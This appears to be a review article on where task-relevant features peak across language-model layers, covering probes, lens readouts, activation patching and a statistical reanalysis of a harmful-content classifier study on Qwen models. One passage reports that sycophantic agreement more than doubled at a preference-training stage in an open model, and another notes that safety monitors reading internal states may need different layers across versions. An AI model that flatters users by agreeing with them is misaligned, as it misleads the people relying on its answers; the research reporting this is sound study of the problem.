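# Where task-relevant features peak in the layers of language models, and whether post-training moves them later

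## Layers, probes and post-training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The text passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises the model's internal representation of the text, and a final step turns the last layer's output into a prediction. Researchers can test what the representation contains at any layer. For instance, they can check whether a simple classifier, given only the numbers at layer 10, can tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Repeating the test at every layer shows where a property is easiest to detect, which in many models is somewhere in the middle of the stack.

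Chat assistants go through further training, called post-training, after the model first learns to predict text. Several recent studies report that post-training moves the best layer for reading a feature, or the layer where the model uses it, closer to the output. Others find no movement. This matters for safety monitors that read a model's internal states, because the best layer to monitor may change from one version of the model to the next.

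### How a prediction builds up

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of language models. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. In every layer an attention step then collects information from the vectors of earlier tokens (never later ones), and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

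$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ contains the hidden states after layer $\ell$, one vector per token, and $h'_\ell$ contains the hidden states after that layer's attention but before its MLP. The formula omits some rescaling. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because layers only add to the sum, a feature written by layer 5 can remain detectable many layers later, until another layer cancels or outweighs it.

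After the last layer, the model's output map, a matrix usually written $W_U$, converts a hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Base models and post-training

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token in very large amounts of ordinary text. Everything after this stage is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model prompted with "What is the capital of France?", which may continue the pattern with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. A post-trained model replies that the capital is Paris.

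Post-training usually starts with supervised instruction tuning. Developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining but counting errors only on the answers. Preference optimisation comes next and uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank pairs of answers and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model to earn a higher predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the ranked pairs, without a reward model, which makes it much easier to run, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes.

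Many recent post-training recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO does not use a "critic", the extra network that PPO trains to estimate expected reward, and *WildTrace* (2026) attributes GRPO's efficiency to this.

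A released chat model therefore mixes the effects of several stages. By Lambert's account, Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts. One stage can matter far more than the others for a given behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in OLMo 3 7B, another open model, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed up through reinforcement learning. Comparing a base model with the final tuned model cannot show which stage caused a difference. For that, researchers need the intermediate checkpoints, which many developers do not publish.

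Post-training normally keeps the base model's architecture and starts from its weights, so layer 15 of a tuned model is a modified version of layer 15 of its base. This makes it sensible to compare the two models layer by layer. Post-training also changes the weights in smaller steps. Lambert gives OLMo 2's peak learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, as 0.0003 in base training and 0.00001 in instruction tuning.

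Tuned models take input in a chat template, which uses control tokens to mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's begins. These tokens appear rarely or never in a base model's training data, so anyone comparing the two models has to decide whether to use the template for both, use it for neither, or use each model's usual format.

### Training a probe on every layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from frozen hidden states. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced layer-by-layer probing in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They found that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth, up to the last layer, in networks trained to separate those classes at that layer. A language model's last layer is used to predict the next token, so a property such as harmfulness need not be easiest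 to detect there.

To probe for harmful requests, a researcher might start with 1,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. The researcher runs them through the model without changing its weights and saves the hidden states after every layer. Each request has many tokens, so the researcher has to choose which token's hidden states to use. The last token is a common choice because attention lets it draw on all the tokens before it. In a post-trained model with a chat template, the last token is often a control token rather than part of the request.

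For one layer, the researcher then fits a logistic regression on 800 of the requests. It computes

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_\ell + b)}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the saved vector, and $w$ (one weight for each number in the vector) and $b$ are the only quantities the fit adjusts. A probability above one half counts as "harmful". The other 200 requests serve as the test. Holding them back is essential, because a hidden state can easily contain more numbers than there are training requests, and a linear classifier in that position can fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones. The researcher repeats the fit from scratch for each layer and plots test accuracy against depth. The plot is the probe curve, and its highest point is the peak layer.

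An invented curve for an invented 12-layer model might look like this, with each mark standing for two percentage points above the 50% that guessing would score:

```
INVENTED EXAMPLE: accuracy on 200 held-out requests

layer  1   58%  ####
layer  2   64%  #######
layer  3   70%  ##########
layer  4   78%  ##############
layer  5   86%  ##################
layer  6   90%  ####################
layer  7   92%  #####################
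layer  8   94%  ######################  <-- peak layer
layer  9   92%  #####################
layer 10   90%  ####################
layer 11   86%  ##################
layer 12   84%  #################
```

The peak layer is 8, and its relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, is 8/12 or 0.67. Relative depth allows comparison between models with different numbers of layers. The curve is nearly flat at the top. Layer 8 beats layers 7 and 9 by four requests out of 200, so a new set of test requests could easily reverse the order. A reported shift of one or two layers in the peak therefore means little without repeated runs. Among their standards for probing, Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report the trend across layers as well as the peak, and to check that results hold across random seeds and data splits.

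### What a probe score leaves open

A probe's high accuracy can come mostly from its own learning rather than from information in the model's hidden states. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on two tasks using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the more flexible one. This is a good reason to stay with linear probes, since the extra layer raised accuracy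 by only 0.1 points.

They also found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because probes could identify each word more easily from the first layer. The best layer therefore depended on the metric, even with the same model, data and type of probe.

Belinkov's (2021) standard review of the method, *Probing Classifiers*, notes that controls using random word labels suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Researchers have since designed controls for the shortcuts that probes could exploit in their own data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on successive steps of a model's written reasoning, where a state's position in the sequence could reveal its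 label. It describes a control that shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes scored an average of 0.284 higher than these controls on a ranking metric where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Testing a probe on held-out examples from its own dataset does not rule out every shortcut. Harmful requests in one collection may share a topic or phrasing that harmless ones lack. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe on Google's Gemma-3-4b-it reached 99.6% on held-out requests from its own data but 29.5% on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found the same problem with sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where the model has to work out who leaves. When the training set did not include the test verbs, accuracy on these sentences fell by at least 30 points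 for six of the seven models, because much of what those probes had learned was which verb goes with which answer.

A probe could pass all these checks and still pick up information that the model ignores, because the researcher trains it after the fact and the procedure doesn't test its effect on the model's own predictions. Belinkov describes experiments by Elazar and colleagues that removed a property from the hidden states and then measured the model's performance at its original task. Removing a property that probes could read very well did not always do much damage. A low probe score doesn't show that the information is absent either, since it may only be in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract. Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a model's representations are hard to defend, while relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted are more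 feasible. Comparing a base model with its tuned version is a relative claim, so it is easier to defend, but it still concerns only how easily a property can be extracted.

### Lens readouts and activation patching

One way to get closer to how the model itself uses a feature is to apply its output map to an intermediate layer instead of training a classifier. The logit lens computes $W_U h_\ell$, the scores the model would give each next token if it stopped after layer $\ell$. To test a feature, a researcher chooses tokens that express it, such as "John" and "Mary" in the example above, and checks which one scores higher at each layer. The same scores show at which layer the model reaches its final answer.

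The logit lens can fail on earlier layers because training fits $W_U$ to the last layer's hidden states, and earlier layers may store the same information in a form $W_U$ cannot decode. A poor readout at layer 10 may therefore reflect a mismatch in format rather than missing information. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning an affine map for each layer. Its readout is $W_U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, with $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ fitted to bring it as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Barez and colleagues warn that this objective can make the readout resemble the final output while hiding the intermediate steps. Both lenses are observational, so they may show information that the model does not use.

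Activation patching involves changing a model's hidden states and observing the effect on its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) starts from two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces one hidden state, at one layer and position, with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved state carries information about the landmark that the rest of the model uses. Repeating this at each layer shows where the swap has the most effect.

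In such a sweep, a successful patch at layer 20 does not show that layer 20 produced the relevant information, because the copied state already contains whatever layers 1 to 19 added. Once attention has copied the landmark's identity to the last token, a patch at the landmark's own token comes too late to change the answer. Overwriting the last token's state after the final layer must reproduce the Louvre answer in any model, because the output is computed from that state alone. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching can test two things. Copying states from a correct run into an incorrect one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original states were necessary, though breaking one of two parallel routes to an answer may change nothing.

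Lu and colleagues used probes, the logit lens and patching on the same 48 sentences, and the results came apart. In the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the best probe identified the right person 93.8% of the time and the logit lens at its best layer 70.8%, while the model's own answers were right 59.4% of the time, with guessing at 50%. In the tuned version the probe peaked at layer 16, but patching had its largest effect on questions of the "promised" type at layer 26. Pushing the hidden states along the direction the probe had found changed none of the answers they tested. The verb problem means the probe figures for so small a model probably overstate what it encodes about grammar. Even so, a single "layer where the feature lives" would be a poor summary of that model, and a claim that post-training moves a feature later could mean any of these:

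- Does the layer of best recoverability move, so that a probe's accuracy peaks at a greater relative depth in the tuned model than in its base?
- Does the layer at which the model's own output map can read the feature move, as measured by a lens readout?
- Does the layer that causally sets the answer move, as measured by activation patching?

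## Where useful features peak

In many language models, probe performance rises through the early layers, peaks somewhere in the middle half of the network, and then levels off or falls towards the output. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern for probes that separate impossible mathematics problems from solvable ones. The probes are scored by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random impossible problem above a random solvable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Qwen-7B, the AUC peaked at 0.963 at layers 17 to 19 and fell to 0.845 at the last layer. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC at the last layer stayed close to its middle-layer peak.

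### Middle layers against the last one

The broadest evidence comes from Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*. They used the hidden states from every layer as text embeddings (single vectors that each represent a whole text) and scored them on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The tasks cover classification, clustering and reranking (sorting search results by relevance). In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The gain ranged from 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near mid-depth.

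The networks differed in design and training. Pythia is a family of base models built for research, and Llama 3 has the same general design. Mamba keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. BERT, an older network, was trained to fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, gives three models' average scores from the last layer and from the best layer for each task. These were 49.8% and 53.3% for Pythia-410M, 46.9% and 50.9% for Mamba 130M, and 64.7% and 66.8% for LLM2Vec 8B, a Llama 3 model retrained to produce embeddings.

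Part of the gain from using the best layer is automatic. The best of 25 layers cannot score below the last one, and noise alone will usually put it a little above, so a gain of two to four points overstates the benefit unless researchers pick the layer on separate data. Noise cannot explain the larger gaps that *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher, 2026) reports for a newer model. On Banking77, where the task is to sort customers' messages to a bank into 77 intents, Qwen3-8B scored 48.1% from the last layer and 71.0% from the best. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that they also support an advantage for intermediate layers in predicting brain activity.

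### Why accuracy rises

Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so it cannot add anything about the input text. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality:

$$I(H_{\ell+1}; Y) \le I(H_\ell; Y)$$

Here $Y$ is the property of interest, $H_\ell$ is the full set of hidden states after layer $\ell$, and $I$ is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) lists this inequality among the results that clash with intuitions about machine learning. If probe accuracy measured mutual information, the accuracy of a probe that reads the hidden states of the whole text could never rise from one layer to the next.

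A linear probe, however, can use only part of the information in a vector. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore measures information relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is the lowest average error (log loss) that any predictor in $\mathcal V$ can reach without seeing $X$, and the second is the lowest it can reach with $X$. Under this definition, computation can create usable information. *Conditional probing* (2021) illustrates this with the task of predicting the sentiment of an encrypted message. A linear predictor gets almost nothing from the encrypted text and much more after decryption, although decryption adds no information to the message. The layers of a network can likewise make information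 already in the input easier to use.

For example, suppose a state contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the feature holds when exactly one of them is 1. The state determines the answer, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. If an MLP step then writes the product $ab$ into the state, a linear probe can compute $a + b - 2ab$, which equals 1 exactly when the feature holds, so it can score 100%.

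Attention also contributes to the rise. The inequality covers the states of all tokens together, so a curve for the last token alone can rise simply because attention has copied information to that token from others.

### Why accuracy falls again

Because base training improves only next-token prediction, information that does not help with it may shrink or change format in the last layers. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens and linear probes to the same multiple-choice science questions. In the larger models, logit lens accuracy stayed flat until 40% to 60% of depth, then rose steeply towards the end. Probe accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of depth and then declined. They also repeated the 32-task MTEB experiment on a wider set of larger models and again found peaks at 25% to 75% of depth, with scores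 10% to 20% above those of the early and late layers.

If predicting what comes next causes the decline in late layers, networks trained for other goals should not show it. Skean and colleagues tested this on image networks, including four that learned from labels, hidden patches or a teacher network. On image classification, those four kept improving up to the last layer, while AIM, which predicts the patches of an image in order, peaked in the middle. This is good evidence for the explanation. BERT fits it poorly, though, because it does not predict the next token and its intermediate layers still beat its last.

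The evidence from text-diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token, is weaker. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), sentiment probes on two such models with 7 and 8 billion parameters started at 86% to 89% accuracy, rose above 97% and then levelled off in the upper layers. Sentiment is a poor test because probes for it also stay accurate near the output of next-token models.

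Some of the lost accuracy comes from the format of the last layer's features. Ulanovski and colleagues trained a small neural network on Qwen3-8B's last layer. It scored 81.4% on Banking77, while the benchmark's standard method scored 71.0% on the best layer. The comparison is loose because the two methods differ in more than the shape of the classifier. On emotion labels in Pythia-410M, the small network scored 34.0%, slightly below the best layer's 35.0%.

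### What the entropy measure tracks

Skean and colleagues link the middle-layer advantage to compression, which they measure with matrix-based entropy. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one row for each token's hidden state, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. Then

$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\mathrm{tr}(ZZ^\top)}$$

Each $p_i$ is the share of the token vectors' total squared length that lies along one direction. The paper mostly uses the limit $\alpha \to 1$, where the formula becomes the Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. If the vectors of 100 tokens all lie along one line, the entropy is 0. If they spread evenly over 50 directions, it is $\log 50$, or about 3.9.

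This entropy, calculated over the tokens of a single prompt, dips sharply in Pythia's middle layers, stays high in BERT and changes little in Mamba. The dip deepens as Pythia-410M trains and is larger in bigger Pythia models. Skean and colleagues take it as a sign that the middle layers filter out detail and keep what matters for the tasks. They also found higher entropy in Qwen 2.5-Math than in Qwen 2.5. Qwen 2.5-Math had further pretraining on mathematics as well as fine-tuning on written reasoning, so this comparison doesn't establish that post-training raised the entropy.

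Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a simpler cause for the dip. In the early layers of many models, the vector of the first token, a marker that opens the input, becomes thousands of times longer than before. If its squared length is 100 times the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, one direction holds at least 99% of the total squared length, so the entropy is close to zero. When they removed the MLP's contribution to this token in the first layer of Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. Low entropy in the middle layers may therefore indicate little about how the model stores the meaning of the other tokens. The experiment tracked entropy, attention and vector length, so it doesn't show whether the long vector affects probe accuracy.

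### How the peak depends on the feature

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, trained probes on every layer of nine Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Qwen models, using nine datasets of yes-or-no questions. They name the models without a chat or instruct label, which suggests base versions. Accuracy in Gemma-7B, a 28-layer model, shows how much the curves differ:

| Dataset | What the probe predicts | First layer | 25% | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
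|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Is a statement such as "Tokyo is in Japan" true? | 0.590 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.950 |
| STSA | Is a film review positive? | 0.668 | 0.890 | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.935 | 0.920 |
| HateEval | Is a tweet hate speech? | 0.737 | 0.795 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.812 | 0.820 |
| Counterfact | Is a less familiar factual claim true? | 0.496 | 0.696 | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.776 | 0.729 |
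| StrategyQA | What is the answer to a question that needs unstated steps? | 0.519 | 0.617 | 0.658 | 0.733 | 0.675 | 0.604 |
| Coinflip | Is a coin still heads up after several people may have flipped it? | 0.690 | 0.605 | 0.765 | 0.880 | 0.785 | 0.570 |

Simple facts about cities are easy to read a quarter of the way through the model. The two reasoning tasks peak about two thirds of the way through and then lose most of their gain. Jin and colleagues use the term "concept depth" for this pattern, in which harder concepts need deeper layers.

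The ordering is less solid than the name suggests. Jin and colleagues define a dataset as easy partly by whether probes succeed on it at shallow or middle depth, so the link between ease and depth is circular. They also ranked the datasets by how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly when asked directly, but that ranking does not match the curves well. The model got 76.9% on Cities and 93.7% on IMDb film reviews, yet a quarter of the way through Gemma-7B's layers, probes already do better on Cities. Counterfact is a factual dataset, but its curve looks more like the reasoning tasks' curves than the Cities curve.

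Conditions unrelated to the concept can also change the layer where accuracy levels off. When Jin and colleagues put a random string such as "aaa" before each input to Gemma-2B, accuracy levelled off at a later layer. Storing the model's weights in 8 bits instead of 32 had a similar effect, while 16 bits made little difference. A chat template also adds tokens, so it could have the same effect.

*Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (Bouwens, 2026) studied a different property, the type of task a prompt contains, using four tuned models and 16 categories. Probes could identify some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, at earlier layers than others. This is compatible with the late peak for reasoning in Jin and colleagues' data, because their probes had to recover the puzzle's answer, whereas a few telltale words may be enough to recognise that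 a prompt poses a logic puzzle.

Bouwens used only 215 prompts, about 13 per category, and is cautious about what they can show. With 16 categories, the study could reliably detect agreement between two models' orderings only if the rank correlation was about 0.65 or more. The order in which categories become readable also depended on how the activations were prepared. The default preparation standardises them, and rank agreement with its ordering was 0.287 for raw activations and 0.101 after scaling each sample's vector to the same length. The data support at most a broad grouping of categories into early, middle and late.

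In Bouwens's study, probe accuracy also dropped in the late layers of Mistral-7B. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* found no such drop for impossible problems in a Mistral-7B model. A late drop therefore seems to depend on the feature as well as the model, although the two studies may have used different Mistral versions.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, probed four tuned models for whether the answer would obey a simple instruction, such as avoiding certain words. They tested three layers in each model and describe the early layers as slightly better. These are the AUC scores at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything:

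| Model | "Early" layer | "Middle" layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The "early" layer is layer 16 of 40 in the 13B model and layer 14 of 32 in the others, a relative depth of 0.40 to 0.44. Most researchers would call that the middle, so the result fits the usual pattern better than the word "early" suggests. Most of the gaps between layers are about as large as the variation between random seeds (0.02 to 0.05). Only Phi-3's drop at the last layer is clearly larger. The probes also failed on types of instruction missing from their training data, with average scores of 0.50 to 0.56. They detected features specific to each type of instruction, so these scores cannot establish a depth for instruction-following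 in general.

### Curves with two humps or a plateau

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found a dip in scores where Skean and colleagues would expect a peak. They tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, as well as embedding models. On MTEB classification, retrieval and similarity tasks, scores rose through the early layers, fell or leveled off at about 40% to 60% of depth, and recovered near the final layer. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always from the final one. Reranking scores stayed flat across layers, and clustering scores improved noisily with depth.

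The dip coincides with the low-entropy region, so Rizwan and colleagues argue that the most compressed layers are not the best. This is hard to reconcile with the mid-depth peaks in the other two studies. The models differ, and Skean and colleagues averaged 32 tasks into one curve, which could hide a dip in some tasks, but neither difference obviously explains the disagreement. In all three studies, the last layer is often not the best choice.

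When a curve has two humps of similar height, a small change can move the peak layer from one to the other. If the humps at layers 8 and 26 score 90.0% and 90.2% in a base model, and post-training raises the first by 0.5 percentage points, the peak moves 18 layers earlier even though the curve hardly changes.

Plateaus cause a similar problem. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used probes to predict which prompts would derail the answers of a 70-billion-parameter model. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The peak of 0.866 could have landed almost anywhere in those 41 layers. Probes that identify the language of a text level off even sooner. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), they scored above 90% in every layer after the embedding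 step in all six models.

One alternative to the peak is the centre of mass, which *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) defines as the average layer number weighted by accuracy:

$$\mathrm{CoM} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, a_\ell}{\sum_\ell a_\ell}$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the probe's test accuracy at layer $\ell$. The centre of mass uses the whole curve, so a few lucky test items barely change it, but real differences don't change it much either. For the invented 12-layer curve above, which peaks at layer 8, the centre of mass is 6.9, while a perfectly flat curve would give 6.5. The two values are close because most of the weight comes from the 50% accuracy that guessing would give at every layer. Subtracting that 50% first raises the invented curve's centre of mass to 7.4.

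### Late peaks and post-training

The results from Pythia, Mamba and BERT describe networks without post-training, while Bouwens and Heo and colleagues studied only tuned models. It is unclear which version of Qwen3-8B Ulanovski and colleagues used, because Alibaba uses that name for the tuned release and calls the base model Qwen3-8B-Base. Comparing a base model from one study with a tuned model from another would confound the effect of post-training with differences in model size, feature and method.

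Some models peak late without post-training. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) reports results from probing each layer of three GPT-2 models, none of them a chat model, for the type of task in the input. In the smallest, distilgpt2, probe accuracy flattened or fell after layers 5 to 6. It rose steadily with depth in gpt2, and came close to 90% in the final layers of gpt2-medium. Gemma-7B likewise scored highest on HateEval at the last of the six depths in the table above. A tuned model with a late peak may therefore have inherited it from its base model.

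Post-training teaches chat models to refuse, so refusal is the feature whose late peak is easiest to attribute to post-training by mistake. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes probes for five properties of question answering in Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy at separating refusals from wrong answers rose all the way to the deepest layer, while the probe for correct answers peaked mid-network. For another property, whether the model would answer correctly about obscure subjects, the layers within one standard deviation of the peak covered nearly the whole network. The late refusal peak might only reflect that refusals and attempted answers usually begin with different words, since the last layers of any next-token model prepare the next word.

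To show that post-training moved a peak, a study must compare a base model with its own tuned version, using the same feature and the same method. Rizwan and colleagues made such a comparison by testing whether a sentence's embedding was closer to that of its paraphrase than to that of a sentence with mostly the same words but a different meaning. Base and tuned models scored about the same up to mid-depth, after which the tuned models improved faster. When they averaged over all tokens, changing the instruction in front of the text left one tuned model's curve almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.993). When they used only the last token, the correlation fell to 0.78, and the curves differed more in the second half of the network, where the tuned models had also outscored their base models.

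## The case for a late shift: harmful-content probes on Qwen models

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained harmful-content classifiers on several layers of a base model and of its instruction-tuned version. Accuracy tended to rise with depth in the tuned model and showed no trend in the base model, so they concluded that instruction tuning moves safety information towards later layers. Their results support this weakly, because the difference between the two trends is small enough to be chance and much of it comes from a single layer. The low accuracy in the base model's layers near the output may also be due to how they ran the classifiers.

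### Two planes for each kind of harm

The texts come from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions paired with a chatbot's answers. Crowdworkers checked each pair for 14 kinds of harm, including self-harm, terrorism and privacy violations (*BeaverTails*, 2023). Uehara and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kind on equal numbers of harmful and safe pairs, so guessing would score 50%. Because the dataset supplies the answers, the base and tuned models can be given the same texts, and differences in what they would have written do not affect the comparison.

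The classifier first turns a hidden state $h$ into a list of features $z$ with a small learned network. It then checks $z$ against two planes and calls the text safe only if both conditions hold:

$$\varphi_1 \cdot z \le \xi_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi_2 \cdot z \le \xi_2$$

Training adjusts the directions $\varphi_k$ and the limits $\xi_k$ so that safe texts stay within both limits and harmful texts break at least one. If the limits were $z_1 \le 2$ and $z_2 \le 2$, a text with features (1, 1) would count as safe and a text with features (3, 1) would count as harmful. A linear probe has only one plane, so it cannot set a separate limit for each of two unrelated features.

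This classifier is also more flexible than a linear probe because it learns its own features. In the later experiments, the feature network maps 4,096 inputs to 16,384 outputs and has about 67 million weights. Uehara and colleagues report no control tasks to measure how much of its accuracy comes from memorising.

### The layer sweep

Uehara and colleagues took nine of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-9B and of its base model, and trained two-plane classifiers on each, starting from random directions. These are the average accuracies over the 14 kinds of harm:

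| Layer | Relative depth | Tuned | Base | Tuned minus base (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.910 | 0.956 | −4.6 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.952 | 0.949 | +0.3 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.931 | 0.928 | +0.3 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.921 | 0.938 | −1.7 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.949 | 0.956 | −0.7 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 0.910 | 0.951 | −4.1 |
| 28 | 0.88 | 0.964 | 0.951 | +1.3 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.985 | 0.934 | +5.1 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.972 | 0.942 | +3.0 |

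They ran the same sweep on a smaller and older model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. Accuracy rose from 0.812 at layer 4 to 0.890 at layer 28, the final layer, with a dip at layer 20. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b they tested only layers 20 and 24 (0.874 and 0.881), too few to show a trend.

They summarised each curve with Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which ranks the layers by depth and again by accuracy, and measures how well the two rankings agree. A value of 1 means accuracy rises from each layer to the next, and 0 means it has no overall tendency to rise or fall with depth.

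| Model | $\rho$ with depth | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 0.929 | 0.62 to 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, tuned | 0.661 | −0.05 to 0.93 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | −0.210 | −0.79 to 0.56 | 0.587 |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if accuracy had no real trend with depth. Uehara and colleagues considered two explanations for the rising curves. Safety information might build up in any model as it processes the text, or instruction tuning might concentrate it in the late layers. They favoured the second explanation because the base model had no trend.

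They also describe the spread across layers as about 3 points, compared with about 8 points between models. The 3-point figure fits only the base model, whose scores span 2.8 points. Scores span 7.5 points for the tuned 9B model and 7.8 for the 1.5B model.

### Comparing the trends directly

Only the 1.5B model has a clearly significant trend, and Uehara and colleagues did not test its base version. The argument therefore depends on the 9B pair, where the tuned model's trend narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold and the base model's trend is far from significant.

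It is a common statistical error to conclude that two models differ because a trend is statistically significant in only one of them. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* gives an example in which one experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is significant, and another estimates 10 with the same standard error, which is not. The difference is 15, with a standard error of $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} = 14.1$, so the two experiments are compatible with the same effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) makes the same point about correlations. With 20 participants in each of two groups, a correlation can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the relationship is virtually identical.

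The remedy is to test the difference itself. Correlations have awkward error distributions near 1 and −1, so the usual test first converts each one with the Fisher transformation:

$$z(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of points behind the correlation, which is nine layers for each model. The calculation for the 9B pair goes as follows:

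1. The tuned model's 0.661 becomes 0.795, and the base model's −0.210 becomes −0.213.
2. The difference is 0.795 + 0.213 = 1.008.
3. Its standard error is $\sqrt{1/6 + 1/6} = 0.577$.
4. Dividing gives 1.008 / 0.577 ≈ 1.75, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.08.

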